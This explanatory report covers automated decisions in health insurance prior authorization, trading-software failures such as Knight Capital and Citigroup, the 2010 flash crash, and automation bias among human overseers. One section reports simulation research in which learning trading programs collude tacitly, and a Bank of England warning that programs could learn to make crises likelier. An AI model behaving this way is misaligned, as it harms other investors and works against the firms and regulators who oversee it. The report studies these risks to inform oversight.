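An initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, according to KFF's summary of the inspector general's 2026 findings. Many patients pay a daily charge if they wait in hospital. The evidence on medical harm is weaker. In a 2023 American Medical Association survey cited by the Senate subcommittee, 24% of physicians said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient. Doctors see the consequences firsthand, but many also resent the paperwork, and the survey didn't distinguish decisions made with software from other decisions.

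Some studies cited by the subcommittee, however, found that Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare but did as well or better, for example by returning to hospital less often. This suggests that some of the extra care in traditional Medicare was unnecessary. But research comparing the two programmes mostly uses data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denials rose. Average outcomes can also be good even if a minority of patients come to serious harm.

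Unneeded care is expensive. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term hospital, $24,000 for a rehabilitation hospital and $16,000 for a nursing home. Medicare saved about $650 million over four years by requiring prior authorization for regular non-emergency ambulance trips, and the government expanded the programme nationwide.

Software can also speed up approval. One UnitedHealthcare tool cut six to ten minutes from each review by pointing reviewers to the relevant evidence in a file. A CVS spokesman quoted by California Insider said the company approves more than 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours, many of them instantly. This speed benefits most patients, since their requests would have been approved anyway.

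Human reviewers aren't a reliable standard either. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that one company reversed 14% of its appealed rehabilitation denials, while another reversed 86%. Differences in patients and paperwork may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. A program that applied Medicare's rules consistently could treat patients more evenly, if it encoded those rules correctly.

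### WISeR, the government's own experiment

The US government is now testing AI reviews in traditional Medicare, which has required prior authorization for only a few services. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

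WISeR covers services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some treatments for back and joint pain. It does not cover nursing home stays. Technology companies use AI to review each request and issue an initial decision, but a licensed clinician must approve any denial before it becomes formal, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

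The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced in 2025 that it would pay these companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent. The version history in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) shows that the agency changed the payment method shortly before the launch. A company that earns more when Medicare spends less has a reason to deny doubtful requests. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that Medicare has had this problem before, when auditors working for contingency fees issued so many denials that a large backlog of appeals built up.

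Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports the first results, from Texas, using Washington Post figures. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and physician review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of the 38 requests per 100 that had failed the first step, so unlike the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches, they evidently disagreed with the initial result more often than not. This suggests that the first step was much too strict, and each unnecessary referral to a physician can delay treatment.

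The final denial rate of 16% is about twice the rate in Medicare Advantage, but the comparison is unfair because WISeR covers only services that officials already consider suspect. Reviewers denied 22.9% of requests in 2024 in traditional Medicare's existing prior authorization programmes, which also focus on a limited set of services. The Texas figures also cover only one state and a short early period.

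Hospitals report longer waits. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office, presents data from 16 hospitals in Washington State. Their trade association, which has an interest in the outcome, gathered the data. Since June 2026, doctors and hospitals with an approval rate of at least 80% have received a one-year exemption, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). This should shorten the wait for their patients.

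Appeals will be an even worse guide to errors under WISeR than in Medicare Advantage. DLA Piper explains that a doctor or hospital can appeal only after providing the service and submitting the bill, so nobody can appeal a denial that stops the treatment. A random audit of denials, like the one from 2019, would avoid this problem. In a June 2026 letter, Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for more basic figures from each state, including how many requests the companies approve, deny or dismiss and how long their decisions take.

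## How can one firm's trading software lose hundreds of millions in minutes?

Trading software can send more than a thousand orders a second. If it goes wrong and no automatic limit stops it, a firm can build up billions of dollars in unwanted holdings before anyone works out what is happening. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading in 2012. In 2022, a Citigroup trader in London mistyped an order, approved it twice and set off $1.4 billion of unintended sales. Neither firm's software was AI in the modern sense, and Citigroup's trading algorithm worked as designed.

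### The old code on Knight's router

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges and other trading venues. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated the failure and fined the firm. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the fault back to 2003. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

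The router had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, but nobody noticed because Knight didn't retest it.

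In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. As a result, the flag ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

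Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30 on 1 August, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending small orders for each customer order it received and didn't stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

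Staff tried to find the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, a natural response to a fault that appeared on the code's first day. This made the problem worse, because orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too.

According to an SEC press release (2013), Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The settlement order records 4 million completed trades, about 1,500 a second and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It eventually lost about 7% of the combined value of these positions.

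Knight's trading also affected other investors, giving some worse prices and others better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%.

### Why no limit stopped Knight

Knight had several limits, but none could stop this fault. Its checks for mistaken orders came before the router, and the 212 customer orders passed them because the orders themselves were correct. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison could have caught the fault as soon as the router traded more shares than a customer had asked for.

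A cap on the size of each order would not have helped, because Knight traded 397 million shares in 4 million trades, or about 100 shares at a time, which is an ordinary size. The firm also had a control on prices, but it did not cover these 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened.

The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the morning's average rate, they would have passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so enforcing it depended on people watching a screen. The screen didn't show the limits on positions, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell why, because it held positions from several sources.

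Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders unchecked.

In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, finance professor Varma argues that Knight's biggest failure was that it did not retest Power Peg in 2005. He thinks the SEC was wrong to demand checks inside the router, since code that only receives instructions from other code normally relies on earlier checks. He is right that repeating every check at every step would be wasteful. But the router turned each order into many and was the last step before the market, so earlier checks could not have detected what it was doing. Retesting could have prevented this fault, while a check on the router's output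 would also have limited the damage from unforeseen ones.

### How a Citigroup trader approved a $444 billion mistake

On Monday 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader on one of Citigroup's London desks wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, describes what followed in its *Final Notice* (2024).

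The order system had one box for the value of a sale in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the total, but the field was wrong that morning because its price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price. Multiplying that by 58 million units gave −58,000,000, so the trader saw the expected number. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

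A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 concerned soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once without reading them, and did. One soft-block warning concerned the total value of the basket, but it was at the bottom of the list and showed no figure because of the missing price data.

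A final confirmation box did show the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader, who was the human in the loop, clicked "OK" and approved an order more than 3,000 times as large as intended.

The table shows what happened to the basket, using the FCA's rounded figures.

| | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
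| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | part of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each order separately and stopped any worth more than $2 billion or involving more than 200 million shares. The mistake had made every order about 7,700 times its intended size, so the $2 billion limit could stop only orders meant to be worth more than about $260,000. The average intended order was about $166,000.

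A hard limit on the basket's total value would have blocked the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion at the time of the error. The London desk did not have one until 11 days later.

Citigroup avoided a far larger loss partly because its algorithm was designed to split the orders into small pieces and sell them over the rest of the day. It had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it received when the trader cancelled them 14 minutes later. Even so, Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell within five minutes to just over 4% below its previous close.

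The people responsible for monitoring didn't catch the error. The usual team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As prices fell, they phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. The trader found the mistake alone, after noticing a large and unexpected position in European shares, and needed several attempts to cancel the orders. A separate team reported the problem by email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

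The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

The PRA was especially critical because Citigroup had known about many of the weaknesses. In August 2020 its internal auditors warned that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks. After a minor incident that November, a trader said the same kind of pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. In May 2021, nine years after a similar failure at Knight, a Citigroup router kept repeating one customer's order, generating more than a million orders in a single stock at about 600 a second. A software bug had switched off the check for duplicate orders, so no alert went off, and the exchange spotted the problem.

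### Controlling trades without approving each one

The main US rule against such failures is Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to stock exchanges and similar venues. They must have controls that are "reasonably designed" to block certain orders before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit
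- orders outside set limits on price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

A broker must generally keep these controls under its own "direct and exclusive control" (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010), so it can't simply trust a customer's checks. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

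The rule already applied to Knight in 2012. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied, after an assessment that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the faulty trades had cost the firm, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

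With pre-trade limits, people decide in advance what the firm should never do, and a computer applies those decisions to every order at machine speed. At Citigroup, hard limits stopped $248 billion of orders, while the two steps that required the trader's approval stopped none. Limits depend only on the order, so they work the same way whether it came from a person, hand-written code or a machine-learning model.

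Each limit catches only errors in the quantity it measures, though. Limits on single orders would have missed Knight's fault completely and did miss much of Citigroup's, because the danger in both cases came from the total. Limits also have to be tight enough to stop errors, but tight limits block legitimate trades. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after a 5% price move, and it raised that threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump. The change was reasonable in unusual conditions, but nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error of May 2022. The FCA found that the old setting would have reduced the unintended sales.

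If the limits fail, a firm needs a kill switch, and any delay in using it is expensive. Knight added an average of about $740 million in unwanted positions every five minutes. The SEC faulted the firm for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An automatic trigger would remove the hesitation, but it could also shut a firm out of the market during a genuine rush of trading.

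### Similar failures in 2025 and 2026

Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, made an error much like Citigroup's. On 6 February 2026 it meant to pay small cash prizes to customers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*, staff entered the prizes for 249 people in bitcoin instead of won, and the price of bitcoin on the exchange plunged after some recipients started selling.

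Financial News (2026) reports that Bithumb had credited them with 620,000 bitcoins, worth about 60 trillion won (roughly $40 billion) and about 15 times as many as it held. Its chief executive said that a step requiring several approvals had been lost during a system upgrade. A simple check of the payout against the exchange's own holdings would also have stopped it. Bithumb later paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, according to The Korea Times (2026).

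Approval rules can also delay efforts to stop losses. Nine days after Bithumb's error, an update to Moonwell, a crypto platform that makes loans against customers' deposits, valued a coin worth more than $2,000 at about $1. Other people's trading bots then bought the deposits cheaply. Azernews' *Crypto exchange suffers loss due to AI* (2026) reports about $1.8 million in damage within minutes, which Moonwell's staff were slow to halt because urgent changes needed special approval. Despite the headline, the fault it describes is an incorrect price setting, which can happen without AI.

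Conventional firms still have some of Citigroup's weaknesses. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports an $85,000 fine under the market access rule. According to the settlement, until July 2025 the firm had no adequate system for reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks.

Reported losses from AI agents that handle money have been much smaller. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire crypto holdings, worth about $250,000 by the agent's own account, instead of a small tip. An OpenAI employee had built it days earlier and told it to "make no mistakes". Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money* describes the incident and examines the terms of the AI trading agents that Robinhood, Coinbase and other platforms introduced for ordinary investors in 2026. Under those terms, customers bear the risk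 of bad investment decisions. Coinbase lets users cap the size of an agent's trades, and a similar cap on transfers would have protected Lobstar Wilde's owner far better than the instruction to avoid mistakes did.

Limits are less useful against a series of poor decisions of ordinary size. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer who gave an AI agent $100,000 of simulated money. In its first week, the agent made one good decision and lost money on several speculative trades. After he adjusted it, it returned about 7% in 30 days, while the US stock market returned about 4.5%. A month is far too short to tell skill from luck, and he had repeatedly pushed the agent towards riskier trades because it kept choosing safe ones.

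Professional investors seem more cautious. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders at large institutions said the risk of rogue agents was one reason they expected to keep their jobs for a while. In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that finance had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* quotes the committee's warning that the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly". The article is by a hydrologist who had never traded but used an AI coding tool to build a program that trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision.

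Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a June 2026 speech that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that by July the Bank was exploring kill switches for AI trading.

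## How do many trading programs together make a market fall?

Prices can collapse when many trading programs respond to one another, even if none malfunctions. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value and recovered most of it within half an hour. Investigators traced the fall to one large automated sale in a volatile market, but the seller, the exchange and several researchers dispute how much of the fall it caused. Trading programs that learn may also do harm by colluding without being told to, though the main evidence for this comes from simulations.

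### Half an hour on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale makes money if the index falls. Each contract was worth about $55,000. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator.

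Shares had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of waiting offers to buy E-minis had dropped by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large by combining manual trading with programs that did consider price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the new program sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

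High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Other firms bought E-minis at the lower price and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

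By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were largely trading with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all E-mini volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Offers to buy shrank to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. With so few buyers left, sales of about 1,100 contracts lowered the price by more than 1% in half a second.

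At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It is meant to prevent chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, and the price steadied and began to rise.

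Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after sudden price moves, so many of the usual buyers had stopped trading. Some sales went through at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms had posted only because they were required to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to where it had been before the drop.

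### How selling led to more selling

The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But volume includes resales. If one trader buys a contract from the fund and sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, volume rises by three contracts even though only the third trader still holds one.

Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and the fund sells 9% of the previous minute's total. If each contract it sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the fund's own sale, then:

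volume this minute = 10,000 + 0.09 × *m* × volume last minute

The table shows how many contracts the fund would sell in each of the first five minutes.

| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 6 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,867 |
| 11 | 900 | 1,791 | 2,673 | 3,546 | 4,411 |

With no resales, the fund's selling rate soon levels off. With six trades per contract, it roughly doubles and then levels off at about 1,960 a minute. With 11, it would keep rising until it reached 90,000 a minute, and above about 11.1 it would rise without limit, even though no trader in this example makes a mistake or wants the price to fall.

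Actual trading volume grew quickly. CME Group, which owns the exchange, counted about 74,000 E-mini contracts traded in the five minutes from 2:30 and about 248,000 in the five minutes from 2:40. A seller aiming for 9% of volume would have gone from selling about 6,600 contracts to 22,300. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who studied the crash, argued in a 2014 talk, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, that rising volume sped up the program and probably increased its effect on the price. But some of the extra volume came from other investors selling for their own reasons, so we can't tell from these totals how strong the feedback was.

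### Did one fund cause the crash?

The official report did not name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, an investment firm in Kansas. According to CNNMoney (2010), the firm said it was protecting its clients from losses and was one of possibly 250 traders in the E-mini that day. It also said the crash had harmed it, according to Financial Planning's *Waddell Mutual Fund Among First ‘Flash Crash’ Trades*.

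CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the fund by saying that it accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The second point is consistent with the official report, in which the fund had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. It also counts against the simplest version of the official explanation, because the price recovered while the fund was still selling.

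The 5% figure is less persuasive, because resales make any one seller's share of volume look small. A more useful comparison is between investors who ended the day with many more contracts than they started with and those who ended with far fewer. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had data on every account, found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that these longer-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts during the fall than the longer-term buyers bought. The fund sold almost exactly that many in the same period, so without it, the two groups might have been close to balance.

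Their data also show that high-frequency traders held too few contracts to fill the gap. The 16 high-frequency accounts handled 29% of the day's volume but never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, held at most 1,500. Traders who could offset the contracts by selling shares bought most of the excess. The high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change significantly as prices fell, so there is little sign that their programs malfunctioned. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

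*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers another explanation. Traders normally keep prices in line across markets by buying in the cheaper one and selling in the more expensive one. If they stop, a large seller depends on the buyers in a single market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices stopped matching across markets just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this were the first to collapse. The researchers call their evidence suggestive.

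In 2015 US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one plans to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The CFTC alleged that on the day of the crash his program kept up to $200 million of E-mini sell orders visible to other traders, at times more than a quarter of all the sell orders waiting. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. SIFMA (2020), the US securities industry's trade association, counts spoofing among the main causes of the crash, along with the large sale and the withdrawal of electronic traders. Sarao's orders may have frightened off some buyers, but the CFTC says he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many days without a crash.

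Researchers can't recreate the day's trading to test these explanations because the firms' code is private. The best-supported account is that the sale started the collapse, but it became a crash only because traders were already nervous and buyers quickly resold. The fund's earlier sale of similar size, spread over hours, did not cause a collapse.

### Can a pause stop a crash?

A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move to give people time to find out what is happening and offer to buy. A firm's own limits, such as those Knight Capital lacked, can't replace a circuit breaker, because the market can fall even when every firm's orders are within its limits.

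US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. In the 2010 crash, the Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below its previous close, but the first breaker required a 10% fall, and even that fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m. Under the rules in force since 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a 20% fall closes the market. The 2010 crash would have triggered the 7% halt.

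Regulators also added circuit breakers for individual shares. Under the system they began introducing in 2013, a large company's shares normally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A share averaging $40 could not suddenly fall below $38, let alone to one cent. The SEC had already banned stub quotes in November 2010.

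The five-second pause in E-mini trading is the best-known evidence that halts can stop a fall. CME Group credits the pause with bringing buyers back, and the timing supports this, although the price might have recovered anyway once it was so low.

On 24 August 2015, trading halts seem to have made price falls worse. Share prices opened sharply lower after a fall in China, and the single-share breakers stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Many of these were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which own a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket. With many securities halted, they couldn't tell what the baskets were worth or protect themselves against losses, so some stopped trading. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell more than 20% at one point, while the index was down only about 5%. Further falls then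 triggered more halts. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

Halts can also encourage people to sell early. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that closed trading for the day after a 7% fall. This happened twice in four days, as investors rushed to sell before they lost the chance, and regulators abandoned the breaker. Halts also do little to stop a fall caused by bad news. The US market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on three of them the market closed lower than it was when the halt began. Pauses seem most useful when prices fall because buyers are temporarily missing, and when related markets stop and restart together.

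### Who lost money in 2010?

The $1 trillion figure is a poor measure of harm. It values every share at the day's low, but few shares traded at those prices, and investors who kept their shares had recovered most of their paper losses by the end of the afternoon.

The people who lost money were mainly those who sold near the bottom, including small investors with stop-loss orders. The exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price. Someone whose $40 shares sold for $15 therefore got them back, but someone who sold 100 of them at $18 lost $2,200. The buyer gained what that seller lost, so much of the harm was a transfer between investors. People who sold at depressed prices could still have made substantial losses, according to FOW's account of the official report. The fund probably lost money too, since Menkveld and Yueshen find that such a crash can be extremely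 costly for a large seller.

Cancelling trades hurt some buyers too. If a trader bought shares at $15 and resold them at $38, the purchase could be cancelled while the sale stood. The trader would still owe the shares and have to buy them again at about $40. Traders who fear this have a reason to stay out of the market during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

No reliable public total exists for these losses. For most investors, the financial damage was small and brief compared with the harm from a wrongly ended nursing home stay. A similar fall could do more harm if it lasted long enough to force banks or funds to sell, or if it hit a market that other lending depends on. Kirilenko and colleagues cite sudden swings in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 as a sign that the flash crash was not an isolated event.

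### Trading programs that learn to collude

The fund's program followed a fixed rule. Newer programs can use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, records the profit from each and repeats the most profitable ones more often. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies several such programs trading against one another.

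Dou and colleagues model a market in which a few speculators have private information about what an asset is worth. The more they trade on it, the more the price moves and reveals what they know. As a group they earn most if each trades cautiously, but any one of them can earn more by trading harder while the rest hold back. Competition normally pushes them all to trade harder, which lowers their profits and makes prices more accurate. When the researchers replaced the speculators with learning programs in simulations, the programs kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent to collude.

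This can happen in two ways, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) call "punishment threat" and "biased learning" in an earlier version of the study. Punishment works much as it does between human rivals. Suppose two programs each earn $10 a round if both trade cautiously and $7 if both trade hard, while a program that trades hard alone earns $12. If one trades hard and the other responds by trading hard in the next round, the first earns $19 over the two rounds instead of $20, so it learns that trading cautiously earns more. The programs see only the price, so punishment works best when random trading by others doesn't hide what a rival has done.

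Biased learning can make programs trade cautiously even if none of them punishes another. A program may try trading aggressively, lose money through bad luck and rarely try it again, so it never finds out that the strategy is profitable on average. If every program has this bias, they all trade cautiously and earn more as a result. Better learning methods might remove this bias, but they might also make programs better at punishing rivals.

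Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the researchers themselves say is absent. He has a point about the word, and the distinction matters legally because competition law usually requires an agreement. But whatever the behavior is called, other investors lose by it, because they trade at less accurate prices and the informed traders keep more of the profit.

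The more serious doubt is whether the result applies to real markets. Simulated programs can practise against the same few rivals for a very long time under stable rules. Real traders face changing conditions and new competitors who can profit by refusing to collude. The study shows that programs can collude without being told to, but not whether they do so on any exchange or how much it would cost.

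### What if many firms use similar models?

Central banks also worry that many firms' models could react to the same event in the same way. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, warned in November 2024 that AI could make markets move together more closely and leave firms dependent on a few suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might build up similar positions and then sell them at the same time when markets came under stress. It also said that a program could learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely.

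A regulator who examines one firm at a time can easily miss the risk that many firms will sell at once. Suppose each of 100 firms has a model that sells heavily on 5% of days. If the models are independent, an average of five firms sell heavily each day, and the chance that 20 or more do so on a given day is less than one in a million. If all 100 firms use the same model with the same data, the average is still five a day, but on one day in 20 every firm sells at once. Testing any single model would give the same result in both cases.

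Markets have already had similar crashes with simpler software. Before October 1987, many large investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling futures as prices fell. Their sales contributed to a 23% fall in the Dow in one day. In August 2007, several funds that picked shares with similar mathematical models lost heavily within a few days, while the wider market moved much less. Programs can also act on the same false information. INSEAD Knowledge notes that a flash crash in 2013 followed a fake report of explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account.

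These cases show that similar strategies can make a fall worse, but not that learning models will be more alike than the people and rules they replace. People also copy one another and panic together, and trading firms have a reason to differ, since a strategy that everyone uses usually earns less. But firms that train models on the same data, or buy them from the same supplier, may trade more alike than they realise. To spot the danger in time, regulators would need to compare positions across firms and test how their models respond to the same shock.

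## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

People who check a machine's output usually make better decisions than they would alone, but they miss many of its mistakes. In one experiment, students followed about two-thirds of a computer's wrong prompts, although reliable gauges on the same screen contradicted them. In another, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of mammograms correctly when the software suggested the wrong category. People also reject good advice, especially after watching a program make an error. Whether they trust a program too much or too little depends largely on how good they are at the task without it and whether they see its errors.

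### A simulated cockpit

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the flight monitoring. People with this bias make omission errors, where they miss what the machine didn't flag, and commission errors, where they follow its wrong advice.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of this kind. Eighty students spent just over an hour on a desktop flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

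Half the students had an aid that told them when to press. Out of 100 events, it gave a correct instruction for 88, none for 6 and a wrong one for 6. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. The table shows the average number of correct responses, using figures from Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

| | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
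|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts. The other group's score in the third row is perfect because it had no prompts to follow.

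The aid still raised the total score by five points, because it was right so often. It raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on events it got wrong. One failure therefore cancelled the benefit of roughly four successes. If the students had behaved in the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped improving their scores once it failed on about one event in five.

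On average, the students believed the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. But those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment that Skitka describes, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and having a partner made no significant difference.

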